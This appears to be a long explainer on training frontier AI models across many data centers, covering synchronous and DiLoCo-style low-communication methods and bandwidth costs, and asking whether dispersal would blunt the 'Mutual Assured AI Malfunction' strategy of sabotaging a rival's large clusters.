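# Training frontier AI across many data centers, and whether it protects against attacks on a few large clusters

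## What is the strategy of disabling large AI clusters, and why might spreading a run defeat it?

Multi-site training is the training of one AI model on computers in more than one location. Companies have adopted it chiefly because few places can supply as much electricity as the largest training projects need. Since 2025, some strategists have argued that a state could stop a rival's most advanced AI project by disabling the few very large data centers on which it runs. A project that can run across many locations might survive the loss of several.

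### Training runs, clusters and sites

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training run is the weeks or months of calculation that sets their values. The developer feeds the model data in batches. After each batch, the computers calculate how to adjust every parameter to improve the model's predictions, make those changes and take the next batch. A large run repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times or more.

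Developers train AI models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it takes. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in 2025, puts Grok 4, the largest known run at the time, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One H100 would need roughly 40,000 years to do that many operations. A frontier run is a run of the size developers use for the most capable models of their time.

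Developers therefore join tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators into a cluster. A fast internal network connects the chips because, in ordinary training, they have to combine their results at every step. A site is a physical location that an attacker would have to find and hit separately, and it may hold several clusters. Epoch AI, which estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, generally counts buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, and that boundary is workable for a site too.

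The developer periodically saves a checkpoint during a run, a copy of the partly trained model from which training can resume after a fault. If a copy survives elsewhere, destroying a cluster erases only the work done since the last save. The accelerators are harder to replace than that lost work.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The main statement of the disabling strategy is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, that state might develop new weapons fast enough to overpower all others and might even undo nuclear deterrence. Rivals could not rely on its promises of restraint, so the paper concludes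 that they would sabotage such a project before it succeeded. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and holds that the leading AI powers are already in it.

MAIM's name echoes the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age, but nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that MAIM depends on preemption: a state acts when it sees a rival's project as an imminent threat. The threat of sabotage can work even if nobody can prove who carried it out. The clearest trigger they offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next.

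The possible actions form an escalation ladder, from espionage through covert interference with training runs and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers near the top. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Oscar Delaney extends the ladder as far as nuclear use and expects states to become much less willing to act with each step up. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make the ladder clear beforehand, so that the milder actions serve as warnings. Spreading a run out helps mainly against physical attacks, because the same training software runs at every site and an intruder who corrupts it gains about as much whether the chips are in one place or twenty.

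The strategy assumes that frontier AI hardware is concentrated in a few places that can be attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They add that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI chips for months or years, and that a developer who tried to fix all these vulnerabilities would fall behind competitors. Critics doubt that the threats would be credible or would gain much time. Multi-site training raises a narrower doubt about whether the hardware has to be in a few places at all. Delaney lists it, along with hardened underground data centers, among the ways a determined state could keep going under attack, but notes that compute is currently "very centralized".

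### How concentrated the hardware is

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, describe data centers as attractive targets because they are large, fixed, costly and dependent on local power, water and data lines. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian strikes hit three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupting banks and payment platforms. Another attack a month later damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. The strikes on the Amazon sites are evidence that a state will attack such buildings, but not that an attack can stop a training run, because these data centers ran ordinary cloud services.

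AI computing power is increasingly concentrated in the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single site held about 490,000 H100-equivalents in February 2026. By late November, the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1,475,000. The five largest of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list account for about 28 percent of their total power capacity.

Computing power is less concentrated beyond the largest sites. In September 2026, the 86 sites then covered by Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Ownership is also spread out. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that much of the world's AI compute was not being used by the top laboratories, although their share may rise sharply within a few years. The largest data centers are American. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 percent of the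 capacity of Colossus 2. A Chinese developer confined to a single site of that size would have much less computing power for a training run, so it has a reason to pool sites even without the threat of attack.

Replacing a large cluster is slow compared with a training run, though not compared with projects in heavy industry. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, as long as chips keep arriving.

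### When the loss of one cluster stops a run

A hypothetical country has one cluster of a million accelerators and fifty smaller sites of 20,000 each. A frontier run would take 100 days on the large cluster, but an attack destroys that cluster. If a run has to fit inside one cluster, the same work would take 5,000 days, or nearly fourteen years, at one of the smaller sites. That would effectively end the run, even though a million accelerators still work. If the fifty sites can train one model together without losing speed, the run again takes 100 days. If pooling wastes half of their capacity, it takes 200.

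The case for disabling large clusters therefore relies on the belief that large training runs need one large, contiguous cluster. Epoch AI calls this the conventional wisdom of the field and argues that it is wrong.

The sizes of the sites matter too. Suppose one project owned five sites with the capacities that Epoch AI gives for the world's five largest (1,475,000, 1,019,000, 818,000, 770,000 and 769,000 H100-equivalents), and suppose its run would take 100 days on the biggest of them alone. If the time needed falls in proportion to the number of chips, and distance costs nothing, the outcomes are these:

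| Sites lost | Days on the largest surviving site | Days on all surviving sites together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 |
| The largest | 145 | 44 |
| The two largest | 180 | 63 |
| The three largest | 192 | 96 |
| The four largest | 192 | 192 |

Even without pooling, a project with several sites of similar size would be delayed rather than halted. With pooling, it could lose three of its five sites and still finish sooner than it would have on the best site alone. The times in the right-hand column are the shortest possible, because they leave out any slowdown from distance. They also assume that the chips are compatible, free of other work and under common control. But these five sites serve competing companies, and Amazon's site uses a different kind of accelerator from most of the others.

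### Three layouts

Developers can spread a run in several ways, some of which would protect it from attack much better than others. The least dispersed is to link neighbouring campuses a few tens of kilometers apart. Google's sites around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, each comprise multiple campuses, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Google similarly split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings. This layout is the easiest to run because the links are short. An attacker would have more buildings to disable, but they sit in one region and may well depend on the same power supply.

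A developer can also join a few large sites hundreds or thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart in a 2025 test, and that Microsoft plans a network of large AI data centers for training across distant regions. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 were each trained across more than one data center, although neither company has published the distances. A local blackout or a single strike would no longer reach every site. But each site is still enormous, and there are few enough that a rival could list them all.

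The most dispersed layout uses many smaller sites. Epoch AI sketched a version for the eastern United States: 23 data centers beside existing gas power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. Even these sites would be large. The plants had between 300 and 800 megawatts to spare, and a data center using 800 megawatts would rank among the five largest in the world in late 2026. To go unnoticed, sites would have to be far smaller, and a run of the same size would need far more of them.

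At the extreme, startups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models of around 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Kryś and colleagues reserve "decentralised" for community projects like these, which have no central coordinator, and use "distributed" for one organization training across its own distant sites. A state-backed frontier run would almost certainly have a single operator, however many sites it used.

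Nearly all of these plans are meant to secure enough electricity, and protection from attack would be a by-product. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus for as long as they can find the power, because long links add points of failure and make the engineering harder. It expects them to spread out mostly at scales above 10 gigawatts. A government that wanted companies to spread out so that training could survive an attack would probably have to pay for it or order it.

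### What "defeat" could mean

The claim that spreading a run defeats the disabling strategy can mean four things, and a layout may achieve one without the others.

In the most literal sense, a run survives an attack if training continues. When some sites are disabled, the others carry on from the current model or a recent checkpoint. Whether they can do so is an engineering question, separate from how fast they can train. A run left with a tenth of its chips may continue but finish too late to matter.

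Spreading a run could therefore also defeat the strategy by keeping the delay short. How short the delay must be depends on what the attacker wanted the time for. Delaney treats attacks as effective only if they set the target country's AI development back by at least six months. A shorter delay could still matter a good deal between rivals who are only months apart, while six months would be worth little to a country that is years behind.

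Dispersal could also create more targets than an attacker could practically strike. A state prepared to strike three sites may not strike thirty, because it cannot find them all, lacks the means, or sees that so broad an attack would mean open war. But it would only need to destroy enough sites to make training on the rest too slow. How many that is depends on how well the remaining sites can work together. Using many sites offers little protection if two of them hold most of the computing power.

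Finally, the threat of attack might no longer deter a state that has spread out its training. MAIM is meant to influence governments before anyone attacks, so it depends on what each side believes an attack would achieve. A state that trusts its dispersed sites to survive may race ahead even if it is wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage has some effect even if it only makes a rival spend heavily on protection, because that money and effort no longer go into research. They would also take a rival's decision to harden its projects as a sign of hostile intent. Intent would be much harder to judge from a network of sites that a company built because it could not get enough power in one place.

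## Why does distance slow down ordinary training?

If an attack disables some of a project's sites, the others can finish the run together only if they can exchange results quickly enough. Ordinary training is called synchronous because this exchange happens at every step. Within one building, the exchange takes a small part of each step's time, but over an ordinary long-distance connection it can take nearly all of that time. Very fast fiber removes most of the delay, and several American companies have built such links.

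### One training step

Developers speed up a run by making several copies of the model, known as replicas, and giving each a different share of the batch. In a run with one replica at each of two sites, each replica makes predictions on its own data, and the software measures the errors. The software then works backwards through the model to calculate a gradient for every parameter, a number that shows which way and how strongly to adjust that parameter. The replicas have processed different data, so their gradients differ. The two sites exchange and average them, then make the same adjustment, so that both begin the next step with identical parameters.

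Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce. It involves one number for every parameter in the model, and no replica can continue until it ends, so the run is only as fast as its slowest component. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, point out that one chip running 10 percent slow slows the whole run by 10 percent. A slow link between sites is worse, because every chip at both sites idles until the last gradients arrive.

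How much delay a run can absorb depends on how long each step takes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step took about 20 seconds in Meta's training on about 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI assumes steps of about 5 seconds for a much larger future run.

### Which work can cross long distances

A frontier model is too large for one chip, so each replica occupies many. Developers combine several ways of dividing the work:

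- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own share of the data.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group some of the model's layers, and each group sends its intermediate results to the next.
- Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside a single layer among several chips.

Distance slows tensor parallelism the most, because the chips have to exchange partial results within every layer. Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs four exchanges in each. Light in fiber takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers, so 400 exchanges between chips that far apart would add 2 seconds for every portion of data that passes through the model, however much bandwidth the link has. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a server or a rack.

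Data parallelism needs only one large exchange per step, which makes it much better suited to long links. Salpekar and colleagues explain that in Meta's cluster, a message between GPUs in different buildings takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within a rack. Meta's engineers therefore put all the GPUs of a replica, thousands of them, in the same building, and the replicas exchange gradients between buildings.

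Google uses data parallelism between sites, but pipeline parallelism can also span them. Palak, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training*, prefer it for long links because the intermediate results for one portion of data are small (96 megabytes in their test), while data parallelism has to send gradients for the whole model. But the sites with the later layers idle until the first results reach them, and results have to be sent again for every portion of data. Pipelining would also be a poor fit for a project under attack, because no site would hold the complete model, and losing one would halt the run until another site had loaded the missing layers.

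### Bandwidth and latency

Latency and bandwidth both limit a long link. Latency is the delay before the first bit arrives. The speed of light in fiber makes it at least about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometers each way. Bandwidth is the number of bits the link can carry per second, which a developer can increase by buying more fibers or better equipment for their ends.

For gradients, bandwidth is usually the tighter limit. A model with 100 billion parameters has 100 billion gradients. At 4 bytes each, they come to 400 gigabytes, or 3,200 gigabits. Sending them once takes 320 seconds at 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), the speed of a good business internet connection, and 4 seconds at 800 Gbps. A latency of 5 milliseconds hardly matters in either case. If the chips do nothing during the transfer, the run slows down as follows:

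| Bandwidth between the two sites | Time to send 400 GB | Length of the run if a step takes 5 seconds | Length of the run if a step takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbps | 320 seconds | 65 times as long | 17 times as long |
| 800 Gbps | 4 seconds | 1.8 times as long | 1.2 times as long |
| 8,000 Gbps | 0.4 seconds | 1.08 times as long | 1.02 times as long |

Frontier models can be much larger than this. With 2 trillion parameters, each transfer would take 20 times as long. Developers can halve the traffic by sending 2 bytes per gradient instead of 4. They can also shorten the delay by sending the first gradients while the chips are still calculating the rest.

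Latency can also reduce bandwidth. Under the internet's standard protocol, TCP, a computer can send only a limited amount of data before it must wait for an acknowledgement, so a longer trip slows the connection. Palak and colleagues imitated long-distance links between six GPUs and found that a single connection carried 1.22 Gbps at a latency of 10 milliseconds but 0.29 Gbps at 40 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds, data-parallel training took more than 15 times as long as in one data center.

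Much of that slowdown came from the software, which opened only one connection between each pair of machines. By opening several at once, the same team got 5 Gbps between machines in Microsoft's data centers at any distance. The machines' combined traffic still cannot exceed the capacity of the cables between data centers, which the team puts at a few hundred to a few thousand Gbps for most links.

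*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) treats synchronous training over such networks as infeasible. It proposes programmable chips inside the network that would add up updates from different sites on the way. Another approach is to exchange results much less often, as in Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method. For companies that can afford it, dedicated fiber is a more direct solution.

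### Buying the bandwidth

Most of the cost of a new fiber route goes on permits and trenches, according to Patel and colleagues, so laying 1,000 pairs of fibers between two cities costs only slightly more than laying 200. In 2024 they thought links of about 1 petabit per second (a million Gbps) between distant regions were a reasonable assumption for the largest developers. At that speed, the 400 gigabytes in the example would take about 3 milliseconds to send, less time than light takes to travel 1,000 kilometers.

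Nvidia's 2025 test is the clearest measurement of synchronous training at that distance. Its engineers trained the Nemotron-4 340B model on 3,072 GPUs in one data center, then split the same number of GPUs equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip between the two sites. Together, the sites trained at over 96 percent of the single site's speed, and utilization fell only from 51 to 49 percent.

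The software limited traffic on the long link by adding up the gradients within each site first and sending only the totals between sites. It sent these totals in pieces while the GPUs kept calculating. Synchronous training does the same calculation at two sites as at one, so in principle distance affects only the speed of training, not the quality of the model.

The test shows that 1,000 kilometers need not be an obstacle, but it used only 3,072 GPUs, far fewer than a frontier cluster has. With more chips at each site, the same batch would take less time to process but the gradients would be just as large, so the same link would slow the run more. Nvidia does not say how much bandwidth it used, so it is hard to calculate what a larger run would need.

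### American runs and plans

Google has trained its main models across several data centers since at least 2023. For Gemini Ultra, it divided each replica's work among the TPUs in a large group and used data parallelism between groups. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023) reports that the existing network was fast enough for synchronous training. Gemini 2.5 ran on several groups of 8,960 TPUs each. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run calculating, and *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) attributes the lost time to reconfiguring the system after faults.

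It is less clear how far apart these sites were. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), Google engineers describe training "across multiple supercomputers in multiple regions" with over 90 percent of the time productive. But they cite the Gemini 2.5 report, which mentions only multiple data centers, and Epoch AI suspects that these were two to four neighboring buildings. Google's newer equipment allows much larger combinations. Google Cloud advertises a network that can join 134,000 TPUs in one data center, and more than a million across several sites, into one training cluster. Google has not tied this capacity to a particular training run.

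OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5 because no single one had enough computing power, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, in a discussion Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*. The clusters may have been close together. In a separate overview, Lockwood quotes an OpenAI paper on power supply that describes synchronous jobs filling "multiple datacenters in the same grid".

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had built a longer link, connecting its new data center in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, the two are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart. Microsoft intends the two, and later others, to work together on single training jobs, with OpenAI among the users. The network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Construction in Wisconsin continued until 2026,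 and the Russian trade site ServerNews reported its completion that June in *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026).

Microsoft's announcement did not name a model trained across both sites or give a measured speed. Not every large model needs the link. Microsoft trained its own MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GPUs within a single network (Lockwood, *MAI-1*).

Meta's 1-gigawatt Prometheus cluster will occupy several buildings in one region. Its network technology can carry 16 to 48 petabits per second between two regions, according to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026). Meta plans to extend its AI clusters to regions hundreds of kilometers apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

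### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's design for the eastern United States shows how far synchronous training could extend. Its 23 sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30 percent utilization, they could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, in about 100 days. Each site would keep a copy of the hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model and process a share of each batch in proportion to its computing power.

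The number of exchanges depends on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond the critical batch size, extra data barely improves each adjustment. Extrapolating from published research, Epoch AI estimates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. At that size, the run's 2,000 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

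The design allows about 5 percent of that time, or a quarter of a second, for the exchange. A ring of 4,800 kilometers of fiber connects the sites, carrying 6 petabits per second in each direction between neighbors. At 2 bytes per gradient, sending the data takes about 190 milliseconds, and the trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds. Even if the chips did no other work during the exchange, a 100-day run would last at most five days longer.

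Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with about $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. That is under 1 percent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, and the server racks would cost another $150 billion.

The estimate leaves out optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. With 800 Gbps per channel, each of the 23 links would need 7,500 at each end, or 345,000 in total. At a hypothetical $10,000 apiece, they would cost $3.45 billion. The network would then cost about nine times as much as estimated, but still less than 2 percent of the price of the buildings and racks, so cost is unlikely to rule out the design.

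The batch size is a more serious uncertainty. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory, trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If the 72-trillion-parameter model could not use larger batches, the run would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each. The same exchange at each step would then lengthen the run from 100 days to about 180. Faster links could recover most of the lost time, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time in each step would still add about nine days.

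In other respects the design tests a hard case, because it covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of data. A real project would also use much of its computing power to generate artificial training data and for reinforcement learning, where the model learns by trial and error. Epoch AI considers both easier to divide among sites than pretraining.

### Why the linked sites are large

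Companies accept these complications mainly to get electricity. Microsoft says it put its second site so far from the first because of the land and power available there. Epoch AI reports that in the United States, a request to connect a load of more than 200 megawatts to the grid takes over 55 months. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt, and even the highest-capacity American lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Spreading the load across several sites on different parts of the grid eases all these problems.

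None of this gives a company a reason to make its sites small. Epoch AI expects training runs above 10 gigawatts to use sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

Synchronous training also puts small sites at a disadvantage. The volume of gradients depends on the size of the model, not the site, so in the 23-site ring a 20-megawatt data center would need the same two 6-petabit links as an 800-megawatt one. A rack of 72 GPUs in that design can send 28.8 terabits per second. Filling both links would take about 420 racks, which draw some 80 megawatts, even if the racks used their outside connections for nothing else. Separate network equipment that added up the gradients could halve that minimum. To train a model of this size at much smaller sites, a developer would have to reduce the data the sites exchange.

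## How can one model be trained over slow links?

Synchronous training needs very fast links because every site sends its gradients at every step. Low-communication training can use much slower ones. It divides the accelerators into groups called islands, and each island trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging results with the others. An island may be a whole site or part of one. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. On models of up to about 10 billion parameters, it has come close to the quality of synchronous training and sometimes exceeded it. Frontier models are many times larger, and a project that spread out to survive attacks might want more islands than Google has tested.

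### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the method from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every island starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each island takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, without any contact with the other islands. Inside the island, the chips still exchange results at every step.
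3. Each island subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The result is a pseudo-gradient. Like a gradient, it has one number for every parameter, but it sums up H steps of training instead of one.
4. The islands exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. An "outer optimizer" uses the average to update the shared model, and every island begins the next round from the result.

In symbols, θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of a round, θ₁ to θₖ for the parameters that the k islands have reached after H steps, and Δ for the average pseudo-gradient:

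Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)] / k

The simplest outer optimizer would subtract Δ from θ, which amounts to averaging the islands' models. If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two islands move it to 0.97 and 0.95, the differences are 0.03 and 0.05, their average is 0.04, and the new shared value is 0.96. Douillard and colleagues found that this worked poorly. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds:

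v′ = 0.9 × v + Δ

θ′ = θ − η × (Δ + 0.9 × v′)

Here v is the accumulated movement, which starts at zero, and η sets the size of the outer step. The marks show the new values. Momentum moves a parameter further when several rounds in a row push it the same way, while pushes in opposite directions partly cancel.

### How much traffic it saves

A pseudo-gradient has as many numbers as a gradient, so a single exchange takes just as long as before. The saving comes from making fewer exchanges. The 400 gigabytes in the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model take 320 seconds to send at 10 Gbps. If the chips stop during each exchange, the run slows down as follows:

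| Steps between exchanges (H) | Transfer time per step | Length of the run if a step takes 5 seconds | Length of the run if a step takes 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 seconds | 65 times as long | 17 times as long |
| 30 | 10.7 seconds | 3.1 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| 100 | 3.2 seconds | 1.6 times as long | 1.2 times as long |
| 500 | 0.64 seconds | 1.13 times as long | 1.03 times as long |

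In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues used an H of 500. Eight islands trained a 150-million-parameter model for 64,000 steps, after it had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training. They then measured the model's perplexity on unseen text, which is its uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for synchronous training with the same amount of data and computing power. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 cut traffic by a factor of 20 but raised perplexity by 2.9 percent.

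For larger models, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated how much bandwidth would keep the chips calculating 95 percent of the time:

| Model | Length of a step | Exchange at every step | Every 100 steps | Every 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters | 0.8 seconds | 222 Gbps | 23 Gbps | 9 Gbps |
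| Llama 3, 405 billion | 26 seconds | 324 Gbps | 34 Gbps | 13 Gbps |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 20 seconds | 687 Gbps | 72 Gbps | 28 Gbps |

In the simulation, exchanging results 300 times less often reduces the bandwidth needed only about 24-fold. The simulation appears to let synchronous training send gradients while the chips are still calculating, whereas plain DiLoCo stops calculating for each exchange.

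### Removing the remaining delays

Plain DiLoCo leaves the link idle for most of a round and then sends everything at once, so the project has to pay for a fast link that it uses only in bursts. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) splits the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn. With 100 fragments and an H of 100, the islands exchange one fragment at each step, so the traffic is steady even though each fragment still crosses the link only once every 100 steps. For the 100-billion-parameter model, the traffic is 4 gigabytes per step, which takes 3.2 seconds at 10 Gbps.

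Steady traffic makes it easier to transfer data while the chips keep calculating. An island sends a fragment, keeps training, and applies the combined update to its model a few steps later. The update is then slightly out of date, but in the streaming experiments quality changed little when the delay was short. If a step takes 5 seconds, the 3.2-second transfer finishes within it and the chips no longer have to wait.

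Compression reduces the data sent in each transfer. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports a test that rounded each number in the pseudo-gradients of a 2-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 4. The model's error on unseen text rose by only 0.09 percent, but its average score on image tasks fell from 36.6 to 34.4. The error rose by 32 percent at 2 bits and 83 percent at 1 bit, so simple rounding cannot go much below 4 bits. In the 100-billion-parameter example, sending 4 bits per number instead of 4 bytes would cut the transfer from 3.2 seconds to 0.4.

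Even with all three improvements, if one island slows down or fails, the rest have to wait for it. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, described below, removes that dependence.

### How model size and the number of islands affect quality

Faster links leave the result of synchronous training unchanged, but DiLoCo alters the training itself, so its effect on quality needs measuring. Charles and colleagues trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on one, two, four and eight islands, with an exchange every 30 steps. They tuned the settings separately for each combination, then used the results to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters on up to four islands. The table shows how each model's loss, its prediction error on unseen text, compared with that of synchronous training:

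| Parameters | 2 islands | 4 islands | 8 islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

These small percentages represent a fair amount of computing because loss falls so slowly with scale. Charles and colleagues fitted a curve to the synchronous runs, in which the loss is 18.129 × N^(−0.0953) for a model with N parameters. On that curve, offsetting a 1.1 percent increase in loss takes a model about 12 percent larger. The experiments used 20 tokens of data per parameter, so the larger model also needs 12 percent more data, and the total computing rises by about a quarter. By the same calculation, closing the four-island gap at 10 billion parameters takes about 6 percent more computing.

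The gap shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. If the trend continued, a frontier model would lose nothing by training on eight islands. But the fitted curves also predict that four islands would do slightly better than synchronous training at 10 billion parameters, and in the run they did slightly worse. The curves predict loss only to within a few percent, and these differences are smaller than that. Choosing the settings by formula may also have made the 10-billion-parameter results worse. A frontier model may have a hundred times as many parameters, so these results are weak evidence about how well one would train on many islands.

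DiLoCo's good results come partly from its outer optimizer, which improved training even on a single island, by about 0.2 percent at 10 billion parameters. A developer with one large site could use it too. Compared with a single island using the outer optimizer, training on two islands was no worse and training on four was about 0.5 percent worse.

Other findings are more encouraging for large runs. Bigger models tolerated longer intervals between exchanges better than small ones. The comparison also changed little when Charles and colleagues used 16 times as much data per parameter, which matters because developers often train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. However, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested a variant that did worse than synchronous training, and the Decoupled DiLoCo Team takes this as a sign that later training stages do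 not repair such a gap.

### Letting the islands run out of step

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, adds a central program, the syncer, which holds the shared copy of the model. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, which the team considers more reliable than accelerators. In Google's tests the model had 24 fragments, and one came due at each step:

1. Each island trains on its own data and never waits for the others. After every step it sends the syncer a count of the steps and tokens it has completed.
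2. When a fragment comes due, the syncer waits for counts from a minimum number of islands, which was usually one. If there is time to spare, it allows a short grace window for more islands to join.
3. The syncer collects the fragment from those islands and combines their changes, giving each island a weight equal to its tokens × (tokens ÷ steps) since the last update. A missing island has a weight of zero.
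4. The syncer applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment to every island, where it replaces the local version.

Under the weighting formula, an island that has completed twice as many steps of the same size as another counts twice as much. An island that has processed half as many tokens as another in the same number of steps counts a quarter as much. An island that has been out of the run too long copies the current model from another island while the rest of the run continues.

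The grace window was needed to keep both chip use and model quality high. In one experiment, the team ran eight islands on two kinds of TPU, the slowest 18 percent behind the fastest, and added further differences in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight islands, the chips spent 84 percent of their time on useful work, and the model averaged 37.6 on image tasks. When it went ahead with whichever island was ready, useful time rose to 100 percent but the score fell to 25.7. With the grace window, useful time was still 100 percent and the score was 37.0.

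A developer can add chips partway through a run because islands can join or leave during training. The team raised the number of islands from four to 16 at intervals, making the extra chips available for half of the total computing. Training took 62 percent of the usual time, with little change in quality. Synchronous training with the same extra chips took 80 percent of the usual time.

### What bandwidth Decoupled DiLoCo needs

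In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2026) said Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbps across eight data centers, compared with 198 Gbps for synchronous training. Both numbers come from a simulation in the paper of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, in which the chips compute 95 percent of the time. The 0.84 Gbps figure also depends on rounding to 4 bits. Without this rounding, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbps, still 60 times less than synchronous training.

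The required bandwidth grows with model size and falls as steps get longer. A model with 2 trillion parameters and 20-second steps would need about 17 Gbps, if rounding to 4 bits still worked at that size. Epoch AI's hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model, split among 23 sites, would need nearly 3,000 Gbps on each link, compared with 6 million Gbps in the synchronous design. A single rack in that design can send 28,800 Gbps, so the network would no longer require large sites.

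Google also tested Decoupled DiLoCo over real distances by training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight islands across the United States, with three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The run was about as fast as one with all the islands in a single data center, because each exchange finished within the time of one training step. Synchronous training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because a serious synchronous run would have reserved extra bandwidth, and this one did not. Synchronous training loses very little speed over good links, as in Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn, so the advantage of Decoupled DiLoCo is that it can use sites without such links.

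### Simulated failures

Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to cope with broken hardware. The team assumed that each chip would fail once a year on average, which it describes as an aggressive rate. In a run with 1.2 million chips, one would then fail about every 26 seconds. The team simulated these failures and calculated goodput, the share of the available chip time that goes into useful training steps:

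| System | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, without the ability to continue on fewer chips | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Synchronous, continuing on the remaining chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 2 islands | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled, 8 islands | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 islands | 99% | 93% | 86% |

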